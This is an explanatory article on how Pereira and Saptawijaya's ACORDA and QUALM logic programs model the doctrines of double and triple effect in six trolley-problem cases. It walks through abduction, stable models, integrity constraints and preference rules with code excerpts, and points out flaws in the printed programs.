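# Simulating moral judgment with prospective logic programming and abduction

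## The trolley cases, the two doctrines and the basics of logic programs

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to give computers some capacity for moral decision-making and uses computers to study how such decisions work. Since 2007, the computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira, of the Universidade Nova de Lisboa, and Ari Saptawijaya, of the Universitas Indonesia, have studied it using logic programs. A logic program is a set of rules of the form "H if B", where H holds whenever all the conditions in B hold. Their systems take a moral dilemma written in such rules, generate the decisions open to the agent, work out what follows from each, discard the decisions that a moral rule forbids and rank the rest. Later versions also answer questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise.

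Most of the dilemmas belong to the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments that Philippa Foot started in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson extended in 1985. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone does something that kills one. The cases are artificial on purpose. Frances Kamm, in *Who Turned the Trolley?* (2024), compares them to scientific experiments because philosophers construct a case in which one theory permits an act that another forbids, then use their intuitions about the act to choose between the theories or revise them.

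Pereira and Saptawijaya give the fullest account of their early work in a 2009 article, *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*. Their stated goal is a toolkit in which a user can write down any moral rule, and eventually a system for testing moral theories and training people in moral reasoning. They also mention autonomous agents in medicine and tutoring software for children. In a later survey of their own work, *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, they say that they neither defend the moral views they program nor try to resolve the dilemmas, since philosophers disagree about them. So when a program returns "impermissible" for shoving a man off a bridge, the result shows that a certain doctrine, coded in a certain way, forbids the shove, but leaves the question of whether it is wrong to philosophers.

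### Six cases and their target verdicts

The 2009 article models six cases. In each, the conductor has fainted and the trolley is heading for five people on the track, who can't get off in time because the banks are too steep. One person can intervene, which saves the five but kills one man, or do nothing and let the five die.

| Case | What the agent can do | What saves the five | Target verdict |
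|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Throw a switch that turns the trolley onto a parallel side track, where a man is standing | The change of track | Permissible |
| Footbridge | Shove a heavy man from a footbridge into the trolley's path | The man's body | Impermissible |
| Loop Track | Throw a switch that turns the trolley onto a looping side track, where a heavy man is standing | The man's body | Impermissible |
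| Man-in-front | Throw a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where a man is standing in front of a heavy object | The object | Permissible |
| Drop Man | Throw a switch that drops a heavy man from a footbridge into the trolley's path | The man's body | Impermissible |
| Collapse Bridge | Throw a switch that brings down a footbridge, with a man on it, in the trolley's path | The bridge | Permissible |

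The verdicts come from studies by the legal scholar John Mikhail, who presented such cases to people from varied populations and reported wide agreement. Pereira and Saptawijaya aim to reproduce these verdicts, and they call a decision "appropriate" if it matches what most people say.

All six cases have the same number of deaths, so a rule that only counts deaths cannot separate them. Footbridge requires a shove and Drop Man only a switch, yet both get the same verdict, which suggests that physical contact is not the deciding feature. Loop Track and Man-in-front differ almost only in whether the trolley slows because it hits the man or because it hits the object behind him. Drop Man and Collapse Bridge differ in the same way. Any rule that reproduces the last column has to account for the causal role of the man's body.

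In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) argues that people know such a rule without being able to state it. He proposes that humans have an innate moral faculty resembling the faculty for language, and that the trolley judgments follow from tacit knowledge of two legal principles, the prohibition of intentional battery and the principle of double effect. He describes his initial evidence as modest and none of it as conclusive. Pereira and Saptawijaya need only the pattern of verdicts and a principle that fits it, not the claim about innateness.

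### The doctrine of double effect

The programs use a version of the doctrine of double effect that permits harming someone as a foreseen consequence of an act that leads to a greater good, but not as an intended means to that good. In Bystander, the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty, so the death of the man on it is a side effect. In Footbridge, the plan fails unless the trolley hits the man, so harming him is a means to saving the five.

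The philosophical tradition asks for more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, which traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas on self-defence, gives a standard list of four conditions:

- the act is in itself good or at least indifferent;
- the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means by which the good one comes about;
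- there is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Many writers add that the agent must try to keep the harm small and look for less harmful alternatives. The trolley programs mainly encode the ban on harmful means, and they treat proportionality as a comparison of how many people die. They have no rule for checking whether the act is good or indifferent in itself. This hardly matters in the trolley cases, because throwing a switch is not wrong in itself, but modeling an act that is wrong for another reason, such as a lie, would require adding that rule.

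The word "intended" also raises a worry, because people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Philosophers associate this finding with Joshua Knobe's experiments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an agent who turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Many who say that the agent in Bystander merely foresees a death might say that this agent intends one, although both use the switch in the same way. If people's moral verdict affects whether they call a result intended, then a program that takes "intended" or "not intended" as input has already been given part of the verdict.

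Not everyone accepts the verdicts that the doctrine is meant to explain, either. Thomson had long treated turning the trolley in Bystander as permissible, but in 2008 she argued that a bystander may not turn it.

### Triple effect and the Loop Track case

Loop Track is a problem case for double effect. In Thomson's original version, the side track curves back towards the five, so the trolley would come round and kill them if the man were not there to stop it. Hitting him is causally necessary for the rescue, as in Footbridge, so double effect forbids throwing the switch. Thomson thought it permissible, and asked how an extra stretch of track could make a moral difference. Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, reports that most moral philosophers who have given an opinion agree with her, while lay respondents to a similar case split about evenly. Neither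 finding fits well with the plain "impermissible" that the 2009 article takes from Mikhail.

Kamm's doctrine of triple effect is meant to save the permissive verdict by distinguishing what one does *in order that* a harm occur from what one does *because* it will occur. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, describes Kamm's example of a host who wants to give a party for fun, but would not give it if it meant cleaning up alone. The host foresees that the guests will feel indebted and help. So the host gives the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. Kamm concludes that a common test of intention is faulty, because someone who would not have acted without a certain effect did not necessarily intend it.

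On this argument, the agent in Loop Track first faces a trolley coming at the five from the front, and throwing the switch solves that problem. Doing so creates a second problem, a trolley coming at them from behind, which the man's presence on the loop solves. The agent acts because the trolley will hit the man, not in order to hit him. Kamm supports this with a variant in which the trolley would jump over the man unless someone gave it an extra push. She argues that an agent who had turned the trolley need not be willing to give that push, whereas someone who intended to hit the man would be committed to finding another way to hit him.

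Triple effect still forbids the shove in Footbridge. Pereira and Saptawijaya make the same point with a variant of Loop Track in which the side track is empty and the agent, after throwing the switch, can also shove a man onto it. Triple effect forbids this shove because it is a separate act whose only purpose is to put a body in front of the trolley. In the ordinary Loop Track, the man is already standing there. The programmers can therefore distinguish the cases by checking whether a further action was needed to put the obstacle in place.

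Liao raises three good objections to Kamm's argument. First, the agent's goal is naturally described as stopping the trolley from hitting the five at all, not just from the front, since being hit from behind is just as lethal. Hitting the man is a means to that goal. Second, he thinks Kamm's signs of intention demand too much. Suppose a guest who is your mortal enemy asks you for a tray of nuts, and you pass it knowing that he is fatally allergic. You plainly intend his death, even though you did not search for ways to kill him and would not try again if he declined the nuts. Third, even if the distinction could be drawn in Loop Track, Liao doubts that it matters morally, because using a man to remove a threat to one's plan seems much like using him to carry out the plan. Otsuka notes that Kamm herself raises problems for triple effect and does not endorse it without qualification.

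This dispute provides a test of whether a program separates the moral rule from the description of the case. If it does, swapping one doctrine for the other should reverse its answer on Loop Track but not on Footbridge.

### Rules, facts and assumptions

The notation is easiest to learn on a small example. Here is Bystander cut down to five lines, much simpler than the published program:

```
side_track.
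turned ← side_track, throw.
dies(one) ← turned.
dies(five) ← not turned.
false ← dies(five).
```

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and", so the second line means that the trolley has turned if there is a side track and the agent throws the switch. A line with no arrow, such as the first, is a *fact*, a rule that holds without conditions. Published programs also use variables, written in capitals, that stand for any individual. For example, the rule `kill(1) ← human(X), on_side(X), turn_side` covers any human on the side track.

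The `not` in the fourth line is *default negation*. It counts as true when `turned` cannot be proved from the program, so nobody has to state that the trolley stays on course. New information can therefore remove old conclusions. Without the throw, it follows that the five die, but adding the throw removes that conclusion. In classical logic, an extra premise can never remove a conclusion. Pereira and Saptawijaya value default negation because it suits moral rules with exceptions. One could write `permissible(A) ← saves_more(A), not kills_as_means(A)`, which would make an act that saves more people permissible unless it can be shown to kill as a means.

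`throw` is an *abducible*, meaning that no line in the program concludes it, but it can be assumed true or false. In these models, an abducible is usually an action available to the agent. *Abduction* is the search for assumptions that make a goal or an observation follow when added to the program.

The last line is an *integrity constraint*, a rule that concludes falsity. Any set of assumptions that satisfies its conditions is out. (In the code of ACORDA, the system behind the first moral models, the arrow is `<-` and falsity is `falsum`.)

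If the program does not assume `throw`, it cannot derive `turned`, so the five die and the constraint rules out the scenario. If it does assume `throw`, the trolley turns and one man dies, but `dies(five)` does not follow, so the scenario satisfies the constraint. This scenario consists of `side_track`, `throw`, `turned` and `dies(one)`. An *abductive stable model* is a complete and consistent scenario of this kind, containing the assumptions and everything that follows from them.

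Replacing the constraint with `false ← dies(one)` leaves only inaction. If both constraints apply, no option remains, which is a fair formal picture of a dilemma between two absolute prohibitions.

### Two scenarios from two rules, and two ways of reading a program

Default negation can also create alternatives. Take two rules that each negate the other:

```
throw ← not watch.
watch ← not throw.
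```

Suppose `throw` is true. Then the condition of the second rule fails and nothing else supports `watch`, so `not watch` holds and the first rule concludes `throw`, as assumed. The same reasoning works if we suppose `watch` is true. They can't both be true, because each would make the other's only rule fail. Nor can they both be false, because then both conditions would hold and both conclusions would follow. That leaves exactly two scenarios, one for each decision. Logic programmers call this pattern an even loop because the cycle contains two negations. ACORDA encodes its abducibles this way, and the 2009 article also uses even loops to represent circumstances. In one version of Footbridge, either a man or a rock is standing next to the agent, and a pair of rules like these covers both possibilities in a single program.

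Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz turned the idea of self-support into a definition in 1988. Their test for a candidate set M of true statements deletes every rule that has a condition `not A` where A is in M, removes the `not` conditions from the remaining rules, and derives whatever follows from them. M is a *stable model* if the result is M itself. With M = {`throw`}, the test deletes the second rule and removes the condition from the first, which becomes the fact `throw`, so the result is {`throw`}. The empty set fails the test because both rules become facts and the result is no longer empty.

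The *well-founded semantics*, which Allen Van Gelder, Kenneth Ross and John Schlipf published in 1991, gives a program a single model in which each statement is true, false or undefined. It makes both statements in the two rules above undefined, which doesn't help an agent who has to compare two futures. But unlike with stable models, the answer to a query depends only on the rules relevant to it. Adding the unrelated rule `rain ← not rain` to a trolley program removes all its stable models, while the well-founded semantics makes `rain` undefined and still gives the same answer to the trolley question. Lopes and Pereira combine the two semantics for this reason in *Prospective Logic Programming with ACORDA*. XSB Prolog, a programming system that follows the well-founded semantics, first evaluates the query and determines which relevant statements it can make true or false. The rest, typically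 undefined because they are in loops like the one between `throw` and `watch`, go to a second program, Smodels, which computes the stable models of this smaller problem to find the possible decisions.

### From ACORDA to QUALM and after

Gonçalo Lopes and Pereira presented ACORDA, Portuguese for "wake up", in 2006. In the first worked example, which had no moral content, a dentist considers possible causes of a toothache and orders X-rays to choose between them. They called the general approach *prospective logic programming*, in which an agent computes its possible futures by abduction and chooses among them.

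The first moral models followed in 2007. One was a conference version of the trolley article, and another was a short paper by Pereira and Saptawijaya, *Moral Decision Making with ACORDA*, which covers only the Bystander case. The journal article with all six cases came out in 2009, and a book chapter, *Modeling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2011), brought the work to more readers in machine ethics. Meanwhile, Pereira and Han had developed a related system, Evolution Prospection. In 2012, Han The Anh, Saptawijaya and Pereira used a probabilistic version of it to model a jury that must decide whether an unseen shove was intentional.

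The next system, QUALM, combines techniques from Saptawijaya's doctoral thesis, *Machine ethics via logic programming* (2015), for storing and reusing the results of abduction, updating a program while it is in use, and evaluating counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened otherwise). QUALM is the main system in the group's later moral work, which Pereira and Saptawijaya bring together in *Programming Machine Ethics* (2016). The first part of the book covers individual reasoning. The second uses evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread through a population, to examine the collective realm.

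A longer treatment of the counterfactual method, *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, appeared in 2017. Since then the emphasis has moved towards the social effects of AI. Pereira and Lopes (António Barata Lopes, not the co-author of ACORDA) introduced their 2020 book *Machine Ethics* as covering both the society that automation may bring and the programming of moral principles into machines. In *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021) summarise the group's research, including a good deal on regulating AI development. They still reject statistical models of moral dilemmas, which they think ignore the natural constraints on moral agents. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Pereira's publications up to 2023. The last entries include work on the evolution of guilt and two technical chapters on logic programs, but no new trolley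 program.

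## How abduction generates the possible decisions

Before an ACORDA agent can judge its options, it has to work out what they are and what each would lead to. It does this by abduction, in a repeating cycle. *Prospective Logic Agents*, by Pereira and Gonçalo Lopes, describes this cycle in the most detail. The trolley programs use only part of it.

### One cycle of an ACORDA agent

The cycle starts with goals. A program can contain rules that activate a goal under certain conditions, such as the goal of finding the cause of a pain once a patient reports it. ACORDA collects the goals whose conditions are definitely true under the well-founded semantics, so it leaves out a goal that depends on an assumption until that assumption is settled. It joins the collected goals into one query and adds the condition that falsity must not follow. The integrity constraints therefore apply in every cycle,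 even when the agent has no goals. Because goals may conflict, ACORDA also generates scenarios that satisfy only some of them.

ACORDA then reasons backwards from the query to the abducibles that could affect the answer. Each abducible can be true or false, so *n* of them give 2ⁿ combinations, or over a million for twenty. Most of a large program is irrelevant to any one query, so ACORDA never has to consider most of these combinations, which keeps the search manageable.

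Once the system has identified the relevant abducibles, it reasons forward to their consequences, and Smodels computes the abductive stable models. If there is only one, the agent adds the model's assumptions to the program as facts and the cycle ends. If there are several, preferences between them may determine which one the agent chooses.

If the agent doesn't know enough to choose, it can consult an *oracle*, which is any outside source of information, such as a person, a sensor or another program. ACORDA doesn't consult oracles in the first round, to avoid ordering tests it may not need. After consulting them, it runs the whole query again, because an answer can remove an assumption or make a new one available. It repeats this until nothing changes. If several scenarios remain, the agent can simulate committing to each one and follow them separately, although Pereira and Lopes leave open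 how it should manage these branches.

Lopes and Pereira print the log of a complete run of the dentistry example, in which a patient feels pain when the dentist taps a tooth. ACORDA finds three relevant abducibles: a lesion around the tip of the root, a horizontal fracture and a vertical fracture. The first round eliminates none of them. ACORDA then prompts the user for two X-ray results, and the user reports no fracture traces but a dark area. Together these answers count against both fractures, so the second round leaves only the lesion. Adding the lesion to the program activates a new goal, to find its source, and another cycle begins. The tests exclude neither of the two candidate sources, but a preference rule favours gum disease because the patient has pockets in the gums.

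The trolley programs have no oracles, since the programmer supplies all the facts. They also don't declare any goals, which affects how they find the two decisions.

### When an assumption is available

An abducible is not automatically open to the agent. The program must contain an expectation for it in the current situation and no expectation to the contrary. Pereira, Dell'Acqua and Lopes, in *On Preferring and Inspecting Abductive Models*, give the rule:

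```
consider(A) ← expect(A), not expect_not(A), abduce(A).
```

The programmer writes the rules for `expect` and `expect_not`. The rule's last condition, `abduce(A)`, forms an even loop with its opposite, `abduce_not(A)`. This creates two scenarios, one in which the agent assumes A and one in which it doesn't. The 2009 trolley article prints the rule without `abduce(A)`. Read literally, that version would make every expected action happen, because it lacks the condition that lets the agent choose.

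A small example comes from Pereira, Lopes and Dell'Acqua, in *Pre and Post Preferences over Abductive Models*. Claire will drink either tea or coffee. The program expects both, which gives two scenarios. It also has a rule that she prefers coffee when she is sleepy, and a rule that high blood pressure is a reason not to expect coffee:

```
expect_not(coffee) ← blood_pressure_high.
```

If Claire is sleepy, only the coffee scenario remains. If she also has high blood pressure, coffee is no longer available, so the preference doesn't apply and she drinks tea. In an extended version she can have mousse as well, but ACORDA ignores the mousse if the query is only about a drink.

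An expectation can also depend on another assumption. In an example by Pereira and Lopes, a weather forecast makes a tornado an available assumption, and a constraint rules out any scenario that has a tornado but no way of dealing with it. Boarding up the house is an available assumption only in scenarios with a tornado. This leaves two possible futures, one with no tornado and one with a tornado and a boarded-up house.

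Abducibles can stand for the agent's actions or for unknown facts, such as a tornado or a fractured tooth. Saptawijaya and Pereira use them both ways in *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, but in the trolley programs the abducibles are all actions.

### The Bystander program

This is the part of Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2009 program that generates the possible decisions. The bystander is Hank, and the man on the side track is John. It leaves out the moral constraint and the ranking of scenarios, and it groups the rules by what they do, since their order doesn't affect the result.

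```
side_track.
on_side(john).
human(john).

expect(watching).
expect(throwing_switch) ← side_track.

train_straight ← consider(watching).
turn_side ← consider(throwing_switch).

end(die(5)) ← train_straight.
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) ← turn_side, kill(N).
kill(1) ← human(X), on_side(X), turn_side.

observed_end ← end(X).
observed_end ← end(X,Y).

exclusive(throwing_switch, decide).
exclusive(watching, decide).

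false ← not observed_end.
```

The first three lines are the facts: there is a side track, John is on it, and John is human.

The first `expect` line makes watching available in every situation. If Hank watches, the trolley goes straight, which ends the story with five deaths. The line `observed_end ← end(X)` records that some ending has occurred.

Hank can throw the switch only if there is a side track. In the 2007 conference version, Pereira and Saptawijaya made this action available unconditionally. Throwing the switch turns the trolley, and if a human is on the side track, the trolley kills one person. The ending `end(save_men, ni_kill(N))` means that the five are saved and N people die, with `ni` standing for "not intentionally". The programmer wrote that label into the rule, so the program does not infer whether the killing is intentional.

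The two endings have different forms because Pereira and Saptawijaya treat watching as an omission with only a bad consequence, and throwing the switch as an act that achieves something but also has a bad consequence. `observed_end` covers both forms. It also avoids floundering, which occurs when a logic program must evaluate a negated condition, such as `not end(X)`, whose variables have no values yet.

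The `exclusive` lines put both actions in a group called `decide`, from which Hank can choose only one. The first version of ACORDA allowed only one abducible per scenario, but the later version allows several, so the programmer has to declare which actions exclude each other.

The final constraint rejects any scenario without an ending. Two actions give four combinations:

| Hank's assumed actions | What follows | Result |
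|---|---|---|
| None | No ending | Rejected by the final constraint |
| Watching and throwing the switch | | Rejected by the `exclusive` lines |
| Watching | `train_straight`, `end(die(5))`, `observed_end` | Scenario 1 |
| Throwing the switch | `turn_side`, `kill(1)`, `end(save_men, ni_kill(1))`, `observed_end` | Scenario 2 |

Each of the two surviving scenarios also contains the three facts. Pereira and Saptawijaya report that ACORDA outputs the same pair, `[throwing_switch]` and `[watching]`, before it ranks the scenarios.

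The final constraint is also needed for the backward search in Bystander to reach the two actions. ACORDA considers only abducibles that are relevant to the query, and here the query contains no goals, only the requirement that falsity must not follow. To meet that requirement, `observed_end` must hold, which requires an ending, and the rules for the endings lead back to the two actions. Saving the five is not a goal anywhere in the program, and `save_men` is only part of the name of an ending.

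### Inspection and side effects

Given a scenario, one may want to check what else is true in it, such as whether a man was already on the track. An ordinary query is unsuitable because ACORDA may answer it by making new assumptions. For example, it could assume an action that puts the man there.

The command `inspect(X)` checks whether X holds without allowing new assumptions. Pereira and Pinto explain in *Inspecting Side-Effects of Abduction in Logic Programs* that the check may consume assumptions but not produce them. In their example, a thirsty person must drink either water or beer. Beer makes the person drunk, which makes driving unsafe, and either drink makes a glass wet. An ordinary constraint against unsafe driving would exclude beer from the start, even if the person had no plans to drive. Inspection leaves both options open and then finds that unsafe driving follows from the beer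 but not from the water, without having to work out whether the glass is wet.

To carry out an inspection, the system assumes a placeholder, `abduced(X)`, which stands for the claim that X is among the assumptions made elsewhere. It then rejects the scenario if X isn't there. Pereira and Pinto illustrate this with smoke that could come from a fire or from tear gas. Their program accepts tear gas as an explanation only under inspection:

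```
smoke ← fire.
smoke ← inspect(tear_gas).
```

If there is a riot, a constraint requires the police to contain it with tear gas or a water cannon. The program can then assume tear gas to satisfy the constraint, and the smoke rule can use that assumption. If there is no riot, there is no independent reason to assume tear gas, so fire is the only explanation left for the smoke.

This bears on the moral cases because a side effect is something that follows from what the agent is already doing, without a further act to bring it about. Pereira and Saptawijaya use inspection for the Loop Track variant with the extra shove. An even loop makes the side track either occupied or empty, and shoving is available only if it is empty and the agent throws the switch:

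```
expect(shoving) ← empty_sidetrack, consider(throwing_switch).
```

Before any moral rule applies, there are five scenarios:

| Side track at the start | Assumed actions | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Man standing on it | Watch | The five die |
| Man standing on it | Throw the switch | The trolley hits the man and the five live |
| Empty | Watch | The five die |
| Empty | Throw the switch | The trolley loops back and the five die |
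| Empty | Throw the switch, shove a man onto the track | The trolley hits the man and the five live |

When the man is already standing on the track, inspection finds an obstacle even though the agent has assumed only throwing the switch. An empty track has an obstacle only if the agent also assumes shoving the man onto it. Pereira and Saptawijaya take this difference to match Kamm's distinction between "because" and "in order that".

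Needing a further action is only a rough sign of acting in order to cause harm. Drop Man needs no action beyond throwing the switch either, yet the agent uses the man's body just as much as in Footbridge. The program rejects the shove because the programmer has given the two rescues different labels, `standing_hitting` and `placing_hitting`, and a constraint rules out the second. Inspection only helps to explain the result afterwards.

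### What the programmer leaves out

ACORDA can generate an action only if the program has an `expect` rule for it. Hank can't shout a warning to John, for instance, because no such rule exists for shouting. This is reasonable for a trolley case, where the philosopher stipulates the options, but it would be a serious limitation for an agent in a situation nobody had described in advance.

Pereira and Lopes say their method differs from ordinary planning because it doesn't fix the set of possible actions beforehand. This is true in that assuming a tornado makes boarding up the house an option, and updates from outside can add new rules. But someone still has to write the rule that connects a tornado with boarding up the house.

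The same goes for consequences, where omissions are risky because default negation makes the program treat any harm it can't derive as absent. For example, suppose we change the Bystander facts so that six men are on the side track. The rule for `kill(1)` applies to each man but always concludes `kill(1)`, so the program still records one death.

If the side track is empty, the program rejects throwing the switch, even though doing so would save five people and harm nobody. The rule for the good ending requires `kill(N)`, but with nobody on the side track, the program can't derive `kill(N)` for any number, not even zero. The scenario therefore has no ending, and the final constraint rules it out, leaving only the decision to watch five people die.

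These errors are easy to fix. In their short 2007 paper, Pereira and Saptawijaya write the number of people on the side track as a fact, `human_on_side_track(N)`, and carry N through to the ending. This works for six people, and for zero if the programmer states it. Still, the errors show how closely the 2009 rules fit the one story they were written for.

In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) object more generally that the link between an action and its consequences is "stated rather than inferred", and that each new case requires a new program. Pereira and Saptawijaya point out some reuse between two variants of Loop Track, where most of the changes are to the facts. Across the six cases, however, they write a separate chain of rules from the rescuing action to its ending. Throwing the switch leads to `turn_side`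 in Bystander and to `drop(X)` in Drop Man, and neither program contains a general account of switches, trolleys or falling bodies from which these results could be inferred.

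## How constraints and preferences select a decision

In Bystander, ACORDA generates one scenario in which Hank watches and another in which he throws the switch. It decides between them using an integrity constraint and a posteriori preferences. The constraint rejects any scenario that contains an intentional killing. Pereira and Saptawijaya call it *a priori* because it applies while ACORDA is still computing the scenarios, so a forbidden scenario never appears in the output. The preferences then compare the finished scenarios and remove the worse ones.

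### The ban on intentional killing

Under double effect, the first filter consists of two lines:

```
false ← intentional_killing.
intentional_killing ← end(save_men, i_kill(Y)).
```

The first line is the ban, and the second defines its scope as any ending in which the agent saves the five by intentionally killing Y people. The label `i_kill` marks an intentional killing and is the counterpart of `ni_kill` ("not intentional") in the Bystander program. The only rescue in Bystander ends in `ni_kill(1)`, so the ban has no effect there.

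It does have an effect in Footbridge, where Ian stands next to John, a heavy man. Pereira and Saptawijaya make the case more interesting by putting a heavy rock next to Ian as well. With the rules slightly rearranged, their program is:

```
stand_near(john).  human(john).             heavy(john).
stand_near(rock).  inanimate_object(rock).  heavy(rock).

expect(shove(X)) ← stand_near(X).
on_track(X) ← consider(shove(X)).

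kill(1) ← on_track(X), human(X).
kill(0) ← on_track(X), inanimate_object(X).

stop_train(X) ← heavy(X), on_track(X).
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) ← stop_train(X), inanimate_object(X), kill(N).
end(save_men, i_kill(N)) ← stop_train(X), human(X), kill(N).
```

The rules for watching are the same as in Bystander. In the rules above, X is whatever Ian shoves. If he shoves the rock, it lands on the track and stops the trolley, and nobody dies, which gives the ending `end(save_men, ni_kill(0))`. If he shoves John, John stops the trolley and dies, which gives the ending `end(save_men, i_kill(1))`. This ending implies `intentional_killing`, so the constraint rejects the scenario. Watching and shoving the rock both remain available to Ian.

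The ban is absolute. With only John on the bridge, Ian would have to watch even if a million people were on the track, because the preferences apply only to scenarios that satisfy the constraint. An exception for very large numbers would need another rule for when it overrides the ban. Pereira and Saptawijaya list such "metarules", which resolve conflicts between two moral rules, as future work.

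### Comparing the remaining scenarios

The second filter favours the greater good, which the trolley programs measure by the number of deaths. It consists of two rules. The first is:

```
elim([end(die(N))]) ← exists([end(save_men, ni_kill(K))]), N > K.
```

Here `elim` removes every scenario that contains the statements in its brackets, and `exists` checks whether some other scenario contains the statements in its brackets. The first rule removes a scenario in which N people die if there is a rescue that kills fewer than N. In Bystander, five people die if the agent watches and one dies if the agent throws the switch, so the rule removes watching and leaves only throwing the switch. In Footbridge with the rock, five people die if Ian watches and none die if he shoves the rock, so he shoves it.

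Pereira and Saptawijaya introduced this notation in their short 2007 paper to spare users the underlying Prolog code. The 2009 article prints that code too. The code checks the scenarios one at a time, drops any that another scenario beats, and keeps the rest. As printed, it gives the intended result only as its first answer. The clause that keeps a scenario does not exclude those that an earlier clause dropped, so a user who requests a second answer gets a dropped scenario back.

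The second rule removes a rescue that kills at least as many people as would otherwise die:

```
elim([end(save_men, ni_kill(K))]) ← exists([end(die(N))]), N =< K.
```

Suppose there are five men on Hank's side track. In the 2007 version of Bystander, which carries the number of men through to the ending, throwing the switch leads to `ni_kill(5)`. Since `=<` means "less than or equal to", the rule removes the throw and Hank watches. Under this rule, when the numbers are equal, the agent should let five die rather than kill five others. Changing `=<` to `<` would keep both options.

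Neither rule compares one rescue with another. Imagine two side tracks, one with a rock and a man standing in front of it, the other with only a rock. Turning the trolley onto either track saves the five, but the first choice kills a man as a side effect and the second kills nobody. Both choices eliminate watching, and neither eliminates the other, so the program would return both as equally good. None of the published cases leaves two permissible rescues, so the problem never shows up there. But many statements of double effect require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives, and the printed rules don't implement this. A third rule would:

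```
elim([end(save_men, ni_kill(K))]) ← exists([end(save_men, ni_kill(J))]), K > J.
```

### Removing a scenario by its content

Comparing deaths goes wrong when the scenarios differ in their circumstances as well as in the agent's decision. In a second version of Footbridge, either John or the rock is next to Ian, but not both, and an even loop generates the two possibilities. The constraint rejects shoving John, which leaves three scenarios:

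- John is there and Ian watches;
- the rock is there and Ian watches;
- the rock is there and Ian shoves it.

The third scenario has no deaths, so the comparison would remove the other two. Removing the second is right, but in the first Ian has no rock to shove, so the program would have no decision for the case in which John is next to Ian.

Pereira and Saptawijaya replace the comparison with a rule that removes a scenario because of what it contains:

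```
elim([end(die(N)), stand_near(rock)]).
```

This removes any scenario in which people die while there is a rock next to Ian. The output is now one decision for each circumstance: watch if John is there, and shove the rock if the rock is there. Pereira and Saptawijaya explain that there is no need to count deaths here, since the constraint has already excluded shoving John. Counting them with the earlier rules would give the wrong result.

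A rule of this kind applies to one scenario at a time, just as an integrity constraint does. Replacing it with the constraint `false ← end(die(N)), stand_near(rock)` would leave the same final scenarios. Pereira and Saptawijaya class the rule as a preference, but it works as a second prohibition, against letting people die when a rock is nearby.

The rule also fits only this story. Suppose that the rock is too light to stop the trolley. Shoving it no longer leads to any ending, so the constraint that requires an ending rejects the shove. The preference rule still removes watching, because the rock is still there. Ian then has no decision at all when the rock is next to him, although watching is the only thing left for him to do. It would be safer to compare deaths only between scenarios in which the same thing is next to Ian:

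```
elim([end(die(N)), stand_near(X)]) ←
    exists([end(save_men, ni_kill(K)), stand_near(X)]), N > K.
```

With this rule, Ian shoves a heavy rock if there is one and watches if only John or a light rock is there. The rule also gives the right answer in the first version of Footbridge, where both John and a heavy rock are present.

### Loop Track under double effect

The 2009 article has three versions of Loop Track. The first two use double effect. In version (a), there are two looping side tracks, with John on the left one and a rock on the right one:

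```
side_track(left).   on(john, left).   human(john).             heavy(john).
side_track(right).  on(rock, right).  inanimate_object(rock).  heavy(rock).

turn_side(Z) ← consider(throwing_switch(Z)).
slowdown_train(X) ← heavy(X), on(X,Z), turn_side(Z).
```

The agent, Ned, can throw the switch to either track. The rules for deaths and endings are like those of Footbridge, with `slowdown_train` in place of `stop_train`. Turning the trolley left hits John and gives `i_kill(1)`, which the constraint forbids. Turning it right hits the rock and gives `ni_kill(0)`, which is better than letting five people die. Ned therefore turns it right.

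Version (b) has a single loop with either John or the rock on it. Pereira and Saptawijaya report that Ned watches if John is on the loop and throws the switch if the rock is, the same pattern as in the second version of Footbridge. This result requires another rule that removes a scenario by its content, this time one that mentions `side_track(rock)`, but the article does not print such a rule.

The printed program for version (b) also has a mismatch in its labels. Its endings begin with `save(5)`, but the constraint applies only to endings that begin with `save_men`. As written, the program would derive `end(save(5), i_kill(1))` when the trolley hits John, and the constraint would not rule it out. Pereira and Saptawijaya repeat the mismatch in the book chapter. It is probably a slip, since their reported results show that the program they ran did reject this scenario. But it shows that detecting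 an intentional killing depends entirely on the exact label in the code.

### Loop Track under triple effect

Version (c) is the one in which the loop is either occupied or empty and Ned can shove a man onto it after throwing the switch. Its endings have different labels:

```
end(save_men, standing_hitting) ← turn_side, man_stand_sidetrack.
end(save_men, placing_hitting) ← turn_side, place_man_sidetrack.
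end(die(5)) ← freely_goto_maintrack.

freely_goto_maintrack ← turn_side, empty_sidetrack, not consider(shoving).
place_man_sidetrack ← consider(shoving).
```

The first ending is for a man who was already on the loop, and the second for one whom Ned has shoved there. The definition of intentional killing now refers to the second:

```
intentional_killing ← end(save_men, placing_hitting).
```

The constraint removes only one of the five scenarios this program generates, the one with the shove. It allows throwing the switch towards a man already standing on the loop, as Kamm's doctrine requires.

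### The published results

Pereira and Saptawijaya summarise all their runs in a table. The middle column below lists the scenarios that satisfy the constraints, and the last column lists those that remain after the preferences are applied. Semicolons separate the scenarios.

| Case | After the constraints | After the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Watch; throw the switch | Throw the switch |
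| Footbridge(a) | Watch; shove the rock | Shove the rock |
| Footbridge(b) | Watch, with John there; watch, with the rock there; shove the rock | Watch, with John there; shove the rock |
| Loop Track(a) | Watch; turn the trolley right, towards the rock | Turn the trolley right, towards the rock |
| Loop Track(b) | Watch, with John on the loop; watch, with the rock on the loop; turn the trolley towards the rock | Watch, with John on the loop; turn the trolley towards the rock |
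| Loop Track(c) | Watch, with the loop empty; watch, with a man on the loop; throw the switch, with the loop empty; throw the switch, with a man on the loop | Watch, with the loop empty; throw the switch, with a man on the loop |
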